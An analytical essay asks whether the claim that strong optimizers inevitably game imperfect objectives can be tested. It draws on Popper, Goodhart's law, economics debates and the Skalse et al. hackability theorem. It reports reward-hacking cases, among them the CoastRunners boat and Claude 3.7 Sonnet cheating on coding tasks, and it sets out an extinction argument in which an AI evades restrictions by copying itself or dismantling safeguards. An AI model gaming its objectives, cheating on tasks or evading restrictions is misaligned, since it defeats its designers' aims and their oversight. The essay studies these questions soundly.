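# Can the Claim That Strong Optimizers Always Game Imperfect Objectives Be Tested?

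## The claim and what it means for a claim to be testable

A widespread claim in artificial intelligence (AI) research is that any process that searches hard enough for a high score will exploit flaws in the scoring. The standard example is a boat in a computer game, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Their team had trained an agent to play CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical reward. Most people take the goal of CoastRunners to be finishing a boat race quickly and, if possible, ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a boat that scored many points would also race well.

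The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than was possible by completing the course in the normal way.

An *optimizer* is a process that searches among possible behaviours for those that score high on an objective. In CoastRunners, it is the learning algorithm that produced the boat's behaviour. *Optimization strength* is how hard or how well an optimizer searches, though researchers disagree about which measure of it to use. The *proxy objective* is the objective the optimizer receives, here the game's score. It stands in for the *true objective*, which is what the designer wants, here a fast finish.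 A proxy objective is *imperfect* if it ranks at least some behaviours differently from the true objective. The CoastRunners score is imperfect because it ranks a burning boat in a lagoon above the winner of the race. *Gaming* means scoring high on the proxy objective in a way that does not serve the true one, though some researchers define it more strictly. "Reward hacking" and "specification gaming" are common names for roughly the same thing.

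### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The idea is older than machine learning. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. "Goodhart's law" now refers to a range of similar claims that differ a good deal in strength.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write that how much the law's effects matter depends on "the amount of power directed towards optimizing the proxy". They separate four mechanisms and write that the simplest "cannot be avoided". In that mechanism, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest measured values also picks high noise, and the goal falls short of the measure.

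The effect is mild, even though the claim sounds very strong. Suppose a measurement is the sum of the true value and noise, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve around zero. A candidate that measures 4 then has a true value of 2 on average, and one that measures 6 has a true value of 3. The gap grows from 2 to 3, but the average true value still rises. The boat, by contrast, raised its score without finishing the race.

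A harsher reading has circulated among machine-learning researchers since at least 2022 as the "strong version" of Goodhart's law, which holds that optimizing a proxy effectively enough makes the thing it stands for worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines "strong" formally, using the average value of the goal among cases whose proxy score exceeds a cutoff. In the strong case, that average falls to the lowest value the goal can take as the cutoff rises. The paper also defines a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the average rises to the highest value, so the strong outcome is one of several possibilities.

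Writers who collect real examples tend to be more cautious. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) gathered around 60 cases and call the behaviour common, but they claim less about the effect of an optimizer's strength. They write that when the misspecification is slight, a very good algorithm "might be able to find an intricate solution" that differs from the intended one and that a poorer algorithm would miss. Clark and Amodei also hedged, writing of imperfect proxies in general that "Often this works well". People who cite their boat example seldom quote that remark.

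The statements from 2026 are just as varied. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) tries to explain why "reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter". It argues that a simple score gives the same value to quite different behaviours, such as producing a valid proof and fabricating one, and that training pushes a model towards whichever is easier. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, conclude from 26 anecdotes that machine-learning methods "often give you what you asked for but not what you wanted". Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, write that once an agent is sufficiently capable, "it often exploits some loophole" in its objective. They add that most known examples are benign.

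*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) objects to the most sweeping reading of the claim. It argues that compressing a rich objective into a restricted signal "is not, by itself, proof that hacking must occur", because a single score can perfectly rank everything that a particular task requires. Such a score is not imperfect in the sense given above, so it is not a counterexample to a claim about imperfect objectives. The objection does show that "strong optimizers will game every score" does not follow from "every score leaves something out".

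### Four versions

Between "cannot be avoided", "might", "often" and "gets worse" there are at least four different claims, and they would fail under different evidence.

| Version | What it states | What it predicts for the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every strong optimizer games every imperfect objective. | Any strong optimizer that trains on the CoastRunners score will circle in the lagoon, or find some other way to collect points that does not serve the race. |
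| Threshold | For every imperfect objective there is some strength beyond which optimizers game it. | A weak learner may race honestly, but from some level of strength upwards the boat will leave the course for the points. |
| Trend | With the objective held fixed, more strength brings more gaming. | As the search improves and the scoring stays the same, boats will spend more of their time on points that do not serve the race. |
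| Frequency | Strong optimizers game imperfect objectives in at least a stated share of cases. | CoastRunners alone may go either way, but across many games with flawed scoring at least the stated share will produce a boat like this one. |

The universal version is the easiest to refute, since one strong optimizer that does not game one imperfect objective would be a counterexample. It also implies the threshold version, because if every optimizer above a certain strength games every imperfect objective, that strength serves as a threshold for each of them. The reverse does not hold, because each objective might have its own threshold, and some of these might be far above anything that people now call strong.

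The trend version is independent of both. Gaming could rise from 1 percent of a boat's time to 3 percent as training improves and then level off, which would be a trend without a clear threshold. The frequency version depends on how often gaming is said to occur. It is the same as the universal version if the share is 100 percent, but hardly anyone would dispute it at 1 percent. A claim that gaming happens "often" is therefore hard to test unless it specifies the share and the set of cases being counted.

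Claims in the literature do not always fit a single category. The remark by Marklund and colleagues includes both a threshold ("sufficiently capable") and a frequency ("often"). Because of the word "often", a capable agent that ignores a loophole is not a counterexample. Their formal result is closer to a pure threshold claim. Under conditions they specify, virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough.

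The boat example is consistent with all four versions of the claim but doesn't establish any of them, because it shows only that at least one optimizer gamed at least one imperfect objective. Clark and Amodei describe a single agent, so their post doesn't compare weaker and stronger agents on the same score, as evidence for a trend or a threshold would have to. CoastRunners belonged to an internal benchmark for racing games, but Clark and Amodei don't report how many of the games had scores that worked as intended, so we can't calculate a frequency. The larger collections also lack such a count. Dharna and colleagues chose their anecdotes because the behaviour was surprising, so they would have left out flawed objectives that caused no trouble.

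### Falsifiability

The usual standard for whether a claim can be tested comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In the lecture *Science*, which he later published in the book *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) wrote that a good scientific theory is a prohibition: "it forbids certain things to happen". He added that the more a theory forbids, the better it is. Popper (1983) gives the exact criterion in *Realism and the Aim of Science*. A theory is *falsifiable* if and only if at least one statement describing a logically possible, observable event contradicts it.

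Popper's example is "All swans are white". This theory conflicts with the statement that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna between 10 and 11 in the morning on 16 May 1934. Popper points out that no such swan stood there, but the theory is still falsifiable, because falsifiability requires only that the theory and the statement could not logically both be true.

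According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, experience can never verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counterexample falsifies it. A hundred more cases like the CoastRunners boat would therefore not prove the universal version of the claim about optimizers. The counterpart of the black swan would be an optimizer of a certain strength that trained on the CoastRunners score and whose boat finished the race without ever turning aside for points. This would contradict the universal version only if people had already agreed that an optimizer of that strength counts as strong, whereas nobody has to settle beforehand what counts as a swan.

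In practice a refutation is never quite final, because one can always doubt the instrument or add an assumption that saves the theory. Popper insisted that he had conceded this from the start. He therefore asked anyone who puts forward a theory as empirical to describe in advance at least some observations that would lead them to give it up. This modest demand is the one to keep in mind for the claim about optimizers.

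### Three ways to be untestable

People who call a claim untestable may have any of three complaints in mind, and each calls for a different repair.

A claim can't be tested if it rules nothing out. Popper's example is the theory that all human actions are egotistic, which no act of generosity can refute because a believer can always suppose a selfish motive behind it. He had met the same pattern in Vienna in 1919, in the psychology of Alfred Adler. As Popper recounts it, Adler's theory used feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child. The claim about optimizers becomes untestable in the same way if someone counts every boat that circles instead of racing as confirmation and attributes every boat that races to weak optimization. It becomes testable if they give up one of these explanations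 before seeing what the boat does.

Other claims do rule something out, but nobody can yet observe it. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun in the sky should appear shifted slightly away from it. The sun's glare hides those stars in daytime, so astronomers had to wait for an eclipse and compare their photographs with ones of the same stars taken at night. The theory ruled out a definite result even before anyone could check. Popper regarded it as a model of testability, although the instruments of 1919 could not give a completely certain answer.

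Some claims about AI also can't be tested yet. Marklund and colleagues reason about an agent that knows its environment and picks the best possible policy for its proxy objective, and nobody can test such an agent in any environment of realistic complexity. A future instrument or machine may make the test possible. But waiting is harder to justify when a claim's defenders don't specify what they are waiting for. Einstein's theory specified which stars to photograph and how far they should appear to move. If defenders say only to wait for a stronger optimizer, without specifying how strong, their claim comes closer to ruling nothing out.

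Finally, a claim may be true by definition. Popper imagines someone who is shown a black swan and replies that it cannot be a swan, because swans are essentially white. No observation could refute "All swans are white" for this person. The claim about optimizers has the same problem if "strong" means "able to find and use the flaws in its objective and disposed to do so". Every strong boat would then game its score by definition, and a boat that finished the race would not count as strong, however it was trained. Defining strength without reference to gaming avoids this problem.

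Mathematical theorems, like definitions, can't be refuted by observation. Popper placed logic and mathematics outside empirical science without thinking less of them, and a theorem, unlike a definition, can be surprising. But a theorem about optimizers starts from assumptions, and only observation can show whether a particular boat satisfies them. A claim that fails Popper's criterion can still be true or useful; he thought that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly.

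There are three views of the claim. The first is that nothing could count against it, because a defender can always redescribe the optimizer, the objective or the outcome to fit an awkward case. The second is that the claim is a theorem and needs no test. Supporters of this view can cite *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, which proves that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, every proxy reward can be gamed unless it or the true reward is constant. The third is that the claim holds only under conditions that can be stated in advance. For example, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives a very weak effect if the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed, and a strong one if extreme gaps are common enough.

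## The view that nothing could count against the claim

The threshold version is that, for every imperfect objective, there is some strength beyond which optimizers game it. This wording alone suggests that no experiment could refute the claim. If strength is measured in training steps, a team might train a boat on the CoastRunners score for a million steps and find that it races honestly. Any threshold for that score must then lie above a million steps. If the team continues to a billion steps and the boat still races honestly, any threshold must lie above a billion. More
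 runs like these can only raise that lower limit. They can't show that there is no threshold, because there is always a longer run that nobody has tried.

In the 1950s, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called statements of this form, "for every A there is some B", *all-and-some statements*. A standard example is "For every metal there is a melting point". Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, recounts his reasoning. If the supply of metals is unlimited, finding melting points for a finite number of them cannot verify that every metal has one. If the range of temperatures is also unlimited, failing to melt a metal at a finite number of temperatures cannot show that it has no melting point. Watkins concluded that observation can neither verify nor falsify such a statement.

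The claim about thresholds is even harder to refute than the one about melting points, because it concerns everything beyond the threshold. If a boat circles in the lagoon after a million steps and races properly after a billion, that shows only that the threshold isn't at a million. There could still be one above a billion. A circling boat also doesn't prove that the score has a threshold, since a stronger boat might go back to racing.

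Watkins made an exception for statements that limit where to look, such as one that puts a metal's melting point between 80 and 80.5 degrees. The threshold version becomes testable in the same way if its defenders add a number. They could claim, for example, that "every boat that trains on this score for more than ten million steps will leave the course for points." A single boat that trained that long and stayed on the course would refute this claim.

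The argument also doesn't cover every version of the claim. The universal version contains no "some", and it is protected in the same way only if nobody has settled what "strong" means. A defender can then answer each boat that doesn't game its objective by raising the threshold for "strong", which turns the universal claim into a threshold claim. The argument doesn't apply to the trend and frequency versions because they don't refer to an unknown threshold.

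### Breakout and the three rescues

In practice, people usually defend the claim by finding something wrong with a case that seems to count against it, rather than by appealing to the claim's logical form. Breakout is a good case to try this on. In this Atari game, the player scores points by bouncing a ball off a sliding paddle to destroy rows of bricks. An AI agent trained to maximize its score learns some clever tricks and becomes good at the game, and the score remains a fair measure of skill far beyond human level.

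The score is still imperfect. Bricks farther back are worth more, so a high-scoring agent tends to aim for them first, even if a human would rather finish the round sooner. Breakout therefore seems to combine a strong optimizer, an imperfect objective and no gaming, which cannot happen if the universal version of the claim is true. A defender of the claim can set the case aside in three ways, which we can call *rescues*.

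The defender can say that the optimizer was too weak. Perhaps the program contains a bug that yields unlimited points, and a better search would have found it. This suggestion is reasonable and fits what Krakovna and colleagues expect of poorer algorithms, but it commits the defender to the claim that an exploit exists. The lagoon in CoastRunners existed before any agent discovered it, and a programmer who reads Breakout's code may be able to establish whether it contains anything similar.

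If the code has no such bug, the defender may reply that a strong enough agent might rearrange the world to win at Breakout, which nobody would want. But this agent receives images of the game and sends back paddle movements. More training makes it better at choosing those movements but doesn't let it act outside the game. To get the bad outcome, the defender has to give the agent new actions, which is a different change from making it search harder. If "stronger" covers both changes, the Breakout agent counts as weak however well it plays.

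Another answer is that **the objective was good enough here**. Breakout's score matches the player's skill so closely, and the game allows so few behaviours, that there is no perverse way to score. This probably explains why Breakout works, but it concedes that the universal claim is false, because that claim covers every imperfect objective and Breakout's score is one. A defender can reply that "imperfect" was always meant to exclude such small flaws. Unless they can say how large a flaw must be, "imperfect" will gradually come to mean "open to gaming", and the claim will be only that optimizers game the objectives they can game.

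Finally, **the gaming may have gone unnoticed**. The defender can argue that an agent that goes for the bricks at the back first puts points ahead of a quick finish, and somebody may have wanted a quick finish. Whether this is gaming depends on what the designer of the training wanted, and for most people that was a good game of Breakout. If the designer never wrote down a more exact aim, the defender can choose one after watching the agent play. A defender with enough freedom to choose can fault almost any skilful play for missing some aim.

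Each of these rescues is logically consistent. The claim is that a strong optimizer will game an imperfect objective, so if an observer sees no gaming, either the optimizer wasn't strong, the objective was perfect, the observer missed something, or the claim is false. A defender who picks one of the first three may well be right about a particular case. The claim becomes irrefutable only if the defender refuses ever to consider that it might be false, and that is a fact about how people use the claim. Whether its content forces them to use it that way is a separate question, which economists have debated for decades about a claim of their own.

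### The same dispute in economics

Much of economics assumes that people maximize something, such as utility or profit. Critics including Herbert Simon and Harvey Leibenstein objected that people often don't. In 1981 Lawrence Boland replied that such criticism was futile, because the assumption should be read as "For all decision makers there is something they maximize". Following the same reasoning as Watkins, he concluded that this all-and-some statement can't be verified, because nobody can check every decision maker, or falsified, because nobody can rule out each of the infinitely many things a given person might be maximizing.

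Mongin answered with a counterexample from the theory Boland was defending. In that theory, to say that a consumer maximizes something is to say that a continuous function V assigns a number to every bundle of goods, with higher numbers for bundles the consumer prefers. Now suppose that a consumer strictly prefers bundle a to bundle b, regards b as at least as good as c, and regards c as at least as good as a. The function would have to satisfy

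V(a) > V(b) ≥ V(c) ≥ V(a),

which makes V(a) greater than itself. No function can do that. Three observed choices therefore rule out infinitely many candidates at once, and the all-and-some statement is false for this consumer even though nobody has examined the candidates one by one.

So some all-and-some statements are falsifiable. To explain the difference, Mongin discusses a proposal by Simon about what the "some" refers to. If it refers to an observable thing, as in "For every metal there exists some acid that will dissolve it", failed attempts don't refute the statement, because another acid might dissolve the metal. But the statement can be refuted if the "some" refers to a theoretical quantity that has to fit many observations together. Simon's example is the statement that there is some constant k for which y = kx in every observation. If x = 1 gives y = 2, then k must be 2, and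 an observation of y = 5 at x = 2 refutes the statement. This works only because all the observations share one k, since the statement would exclude almost nothing if each could have its own.

The current threshold version is closer to the acids. Every objective may have its own threshold, so a result on CoastRunners doesn't show where the threshold lies for another game. Even within one game, honest behaviour at a low strength doesn't limit how high the threshold could be. Mongin's counterexample doesn't make that claim testable, but it does suggest how to write a better one. Suppose someone claimed that the number of training steps before gaming sets in is always the same multiple of the number of distinct situations in a game. If boats in a game with 1,000 situations start gaming at 50,000 steps, the multiple is 50, and gaming should start at 100,000 steps in a game with 2,000 situations.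 This formula is made up and very likely false, but it's an all-and-some statement about thresholds that two experiments could refute.

*The Falsifiability of the Neoclassical Maximization Hypothesis* (Boylan and O'Gorman, 1987) rejected both Boland's treatment of the assumption as an all-and-some statement and Mongin's argument that it is falsifiable in that form. Boland's answer was that he had been describing how economists use the assumption. Whenever a critic shows that one function fails, a defender can assert that some other function succeeds, whether or not the axioms are falsifiable in theory. Taken literally, this doesn't answer the example of the three bundles, where no other function succeeds, unless the defender can also change what the bundles are.

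*Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* (Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik, 1999) examines that possibility. It agrees with Mongin that combining "every" and "some" does not by itself make a claim irrefutable, and gives a deliberately silly example: for everyone who grew up outside a clinic, there is some pollutant in the air they breathed in their first year that makes people completely bald by the age of twenty-five. Anyone over twenty-five who grew up outside a clinic and has hair refutes this claim. The paper also agrees that inconsistent choices would refute the assumption that people maximize, provided that the observer knows which options the person is choosing between.

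Dasgupta and colleagues doubt that an observer can know whether they have described a person's options correctly. At parties, a guest takes an apple whenever the tray holds several apples, oranges and pears, but takes an orange when it holds several oranges and a single apple. The guest is inconsistent if the options are "apple" and "orange", but consistent if one option is "take the last apple and seem rude". Similarly, a person who eats beef stew on cold days and rice salad on hot ones looks inconsistent only if the observer ignores the weather. Since an observer can describe the options in infinitely many ways, some description will always remove the inconsistency. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that nobody can falsify or verify the assumption of consistency by itself in surroundings that the observer doesn't control, because any test also tests whether the observer has described the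 choice correctly. They add that the same difficulty, which philosophers call the Duhem-Quine thesis, affects more or less every empirical test.

Economists test the assumption anyway, and they know exactly which choices would contradict it (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). Sydney Afriat showed in a theorem published in 1967 that a set of purchases could come from someone maximizing a continuous and increasing utility function if and only if it contains no cycle of preferences with at least one strict preference. Once researchers have decided what counts as a purchase, the data either contain such a cycle or don't. Adena, Huck and Rasul applied a standard of this kind in a field experiment on charitable giving. They assumed that people have preferences over their own consumption and their contribution to the charity, and found that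 the behaviour of at least 80 percent of individuals fitted the standard model. A defender could still redescribe the options for everyone else, perhaps by including their mood that day, but a reader could tell that the defender had changed the description after seeing the results.

With the last apple, as with the bricks at the back of Breakout, a small change in the description turns a counterexample into a confirmation. But an AI researcher has much more control than an economist at a party. Dasgupta and colleagues allow that falsification would be possible if the observer controlled every conceivable feature of the surroundings and knew it, though they think this is extremely unlikely for people. A computer game comes fairly close to that level of control, because the researcher has the code, knows which moves the agent can make, and can run the same agent a thousand times from the same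 starting position. The code doesn't contain the true objective, which is in the designer's head, but the designer, unlike the party guest, is usually available and can write it down before the run.

### When the decisive test is out of reach

A second argument for this view is based more on danger and difficulty than on logic. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) consider what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme will lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask how anyone could find out.

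They work with a weak version of the law, in which extinction follows only in the limit of extreme optimization. This version doesn't specify how much optimization would be needed or whether anyone could achieve that much. Mongin notes in passing that no finite number of observations can disconfirm a statement about a limit, so observations can't disconfirm the weak version any more than they can the threshold version. The weak version is also hard to test in practice, because people shouldn't test it directly unless they are already confident that it is false, and even indirect evidence tends to require building powerful AI.

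That leaves theory. Kovarik and colleagues introduce their method with an example about a rocket. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is aimed at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model could settle their disagreement despite being inaccurate in many ways, but its Moon must move. If the model's Moon is stationary, the rocket will land in the model whether or not Bob is right.

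The corresponding argument for extinction has four steps. First, people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness are hard to define in terms of physics. Second, a wrongly specified goal gives an agent reason to disrupt its environment, because the agent can use almost anything as a resource. Third, humans depend on that environment, so extreme disruption kills them. Fourth, restrictions on the agent will fail if it is powerful enough, since it can act through people, build copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw. The paper uses these steps to derive conditions that a model must meet to be informative about the argument. The last column of the table applies those conditions to the much weaker claim that an optimizer will game its objective.

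| Condition on the model | Example from Kovarik and colleagues | Does a test for gaming need it? |
|---|---|---|
| What people care about is not a basic element of the model. | A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" fails. | In part: the score and the aim must be able to come apart. |
| The agent can alter or dismantle almost anything. | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue, fails because its parts are inert. | No. |
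| Some outcome represents human extinction. | CoastRunners fails. | No. |
| The agent has at least one of four ways around restrictions, such as effects its designer did not know about. | CoastRunners has such effects, to a limited degree. | Yes, in the form of unforeseen ways to score. |
| Someone designed or chose the model to be reasonably accurate. | Chess fails as a model of a medieval war. | Only for conclusions that go beyond the game. |
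| Experts could find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal. | Some variants of poker pass, and the real world fails. | No, but it would help to show whether there is anything to exploit. |

CoastRunners provides no evidence about extinction because nothing in the game could represent it. Kovarik and colleagues allow that a crash might mean the death of the boat's captain, but nothing worse can happen in the game. The game presumably also fails the condition about dismantling the environment, since the boat can't take the lagoon apart for materials. It does better on the condition about unforeseen effects, because its designers didn't expect the boat to circle.

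The conditions are hard to meet together. The real world meets all of them except the last, since nobody can work out the best strategy for an agent acting in it. Simple decision problems meet the last but tend to fail the others. Each condition seems to make a model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex for rigorous analysis. If so, researchers can't settle the question with theory, and experiments might require increasingly powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues raise the possibility that extinction from AI is "invisible to existing scientific methods", but note that researchers may be able to split the question into smaller ones and study them separately.

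The claim that an optimizer will cause extinction is far stronger than the claim that it will game its objective. The agent playing CoastRunners gamed its score completely, and the only damage was to a simulated boat. Researchers can watch hundreds of agents game their objectives without endangering anyone, so the argument that the experiment is too dangerous mostly doesn't apply to gaming, and neither does the argument that a test needs a model of the whole world.

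As with the stationary Moon, we can't learn whether strong optimizers exploit what they find from a test in which the objective offers nothing to exploit. Breakout may be such a test. If so, the defender can improve on the reply that the objective was good enough by saying that the game lacks the feature the argument is about. But if the defender dismisses Breakout as too small and closed to count against a general claim about AI, the same standard implies that CoastRunners, another small and closed game, can't do much to support the claim.

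### The charge of unfalsifiability and the replies to it

Critics of the AI safety movement have used the difficulty of testing its claims as an argument against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay on the website of the AI company Mechanize, responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As the essay describes it, the book's thesis is that training by anything like current methods will produce AIs with alien preferences, and that these AIs will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough. Barnett et al. ask for predictions about the systems that come before a hostile superintelligence, not for a demonstration of the superintelligence itself. They argue that a theory of deep learning without any such predictions is "functionally unfalsifiable".

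They compare the reasoning to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be a kindness or the start of a plot to poison everyone, and a suspicious person can interpret any amount of friendly behaviour as part of the plot. Similarly, they write, Yudkowsky and Soares can attribute an AI's friendly behaviour to training that rewards friendliness, whatever the AI's real motives.

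The book's online appendix does offer evidence from existing systems, including that the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say their list of cases looks just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on it fits "human drives" better, since people cheat too. Both sides can therefore claim the evidence. Cheating on a coding task would help decide between them only if one side had predicted that it wouldn't happen, or how often it would.

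The accusation concerns the wider case for AI catastrophe and doesn't apply unchanged to gaming. Barnett and colleagues themselves list reward hacking among the most plausible future risks because existing systems already do it. The trend version of the claim meets their standard, since it makes predictions about weak and moderately strong optimizers that anyone can train today. A threshold version that doesn't specify the threshold fails that standard, because it is compatible with any behaviour from present systems.

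One reply is that a claim can be untestable and still be true, which is logically correct, and Popper would have agreed. People who had spent their lives in an underground bunker would see things fall but never see two objects pull on each other. The theory that all masses attract would strike them as stranger than "things fall down" and no better supported, yet they would be wrong to reject it. But this example helps the defender less than it seems to, because the bunker dwellers could test the theory. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798 with a sensitive balance, and his experiment would work underground. Gravity has no threshold, so even small masses attract each other weakly, and a good enough instrument can detect the attraction. If gaming also increases gradually with an optimizer's strength, researchers can look for slight gaming in weak optimizers. If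 it appears only beyond some unknown strength, even a sensitive test of weaker optimizers may find nothing.

Defenders of the wider case also argue that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is one half multiplied by itself sixty times, less than one in a billion billion. A person can also be sure that a strong chess program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. These forecasts are sound, but people trust them because of earlier observations. Physicists have watched about half of a large number of such atoms decay within a minute, and the chess program has beaten other players. A forecast that optimizers will eventually game every flawed objective would deserve similar confidence if it were based on a similar rate measured in existing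 optimizers.

Some defenders reply that if nobody can test the claim that strong optimizers will game their objectives, nobody can test the claim that they won't, so the lack of a test shouldn't count against only one of them. But in Popper's strict sense, a claim can be falsifiable even when its opposite is not. "Nobody will ever find an exploit in Breakout" is falsifiable, because one exploit would refute it, while "Someone will one day find an exploit in Breakout" is unfalsifiable, because there is always another day. A sceptic who makes the first claim takes a risk that the believer avoids, which is good method but doesn't make the sceptic right. The defenders are right that being hard to test is not itself a reason to think a claim false, since the same reasoning would often count against its opposite too.

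Strict falsification may also be too blunt a standard, since an observation can make a claim less likely without contradicting it. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that the CoastRunners score has a threshold. They think a threshold, if there is one, has an even chance of lying within the range of strengths that a team is about to test, and that without one the boats would never game the score. If the team finds no gaming, the person's confidence should fall to 67 percent. If they give the next range an even chance as well, another result without gaming lowers their confidence to 50 percent, and two more on the same terms lower it to 33 and then 20 percent. The person now thinks the claim is probably false, although none of the four results contradicted it.

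A defender can avoid this by placing the threshold beyond anything the team could test, but then the 80 percent never changes, and the original burning boat can't raise it either. Anyone who counts that boat as evidence for a threshold has to accept that a boat trained just as hard on the same score, but which didn't game it, would have been evidence against one.

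## The view that the claim is a theorem and needs no test

People who treat the claim about optimizers as a theorem start from three premises: every objective leaves something out, every optimizer has limited resources, and an optimizer moves towards whatever scores well. If gaming follows from these premises and nobody denies them, it is a mistake to ask for an observation that would refute the claim. They give it the same standing as the fact that, among any thirteen people, at least two share a birth month. Nobody has to survey groups of thirteen to know this, and anyone who reports a group with thirteen different birth months has miscounted.

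This view also makes the defender of the Breakout case look more reasonable. Insisting that somebody overlooked the gaming seems evasive if the claim is a generalization from boats and similar examples. But if the claim is a theorem, the defender is only looking for the mistake in the report, as we would if a report said that thirteen people were all born in different months.

The premise that objectives are imperfect is the easiest to accept, though what follows from it is less clear. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would cover every contingency, but real contracts don't. The paper describes AI reward functions as similarly often "unintentionally and unavoidably" misspecified.

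### Hackable rewards

The theorem that supporters of this view can most easily cite comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a paper that also appeared with "Gaming" in place of "Hacking" in its title. A *policy* is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation, and a stochastic policy can leave the choice partly to chance. Let J stand for the total reward that a policy earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

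J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the score and lowers what the designer wants. A switch that leaves either one unchanged doesn't count. If there is no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the score counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but has a lower true value (1 against 2). If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A higher score then means at least one more clean room among the two that count, which adds at least 1 to the true value.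 The owner can lose at most 1 in return, if the kitchen is left dirty, so the true value can't fall.

Now suppose the robot can act at random. If it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads, it scores 0.5 on average and is worth 0.5 to the owner. If it always cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 and is worth 1. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss raises the score and halves the true value, so the rewards are hackable after all. The main theorem extends this result to any environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant.

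The score that ignores the kitchen never puts two sets of clean rooms in the wrong order. It only creates ties, such as the one between a clean kitchen and a dirty one. The theorem shows that if the agent can also choose its actions at random, a score with ties like this always puts some behaviours in the wrong order too. The theorem would add nothing if an imperfect objective were defined as one that puts two behaviours in the wrong order, because every imperfect objective would then be hackable by definition.

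It doesn't help to consider only policies that score close to the maximum, on the grounds that a good learner would abandon the others. A robot that cleans all three rooms but skips the attic one day in a hundred scores 1.99 and is worth 2.99. One that cleans the attic and the bedroom every day and never cleans the kitchen scores slightly higher, at 2, but is worth only 2.

The theorem has exceptions for restricted sets of policies. For any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, there is a proxy that is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so this covers agents that never act randomly. However, a proxy that looks reasonable may still be hackable. If the three rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a score of one point per room is unhackable for such an agent. If the kitchen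 is worth 3 instead of 2, the same score is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more points than the kitchen (two against one) but are worth less (2.5 against 3).

### From a possible switch to an actual one

All of these results concern which policies exist, whereas the claim about optimizers concerns which ones a search will reach. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about that, and they write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so a reward also counts as hackable if some behaviour scores badly but does a great deal of good. If a robot could solve climate change, that alone would make its dishwashing score hackable, though as they point out, it is very unlikely to do so while learning to wash dishes.

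The cleaning robot is another example of this gap. Its score ignores the kitchen, so its objective is imperfect and the theorem applies in full. But a robot that optimizes this score perfectly cleans the attic and the bedroom every day, so the owner always gets at least two clean rooms out of three, and few owners would call that gaming. Whether the robot also cleans the kitchen depends on facts that the theorem leaves out, such as where its training started and whether cleaning the kitchen takes time away from the other two rooms.

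Skalse and colleagues also mention experiments from 2022 in which Alexander Pan and his co-authors built flawed proxies by hand and optimized them, which led to hacking in five of nine settings. A theorem that practically every proxy is hackable can't explain why hacking occurred in those five settings and not in the other four.

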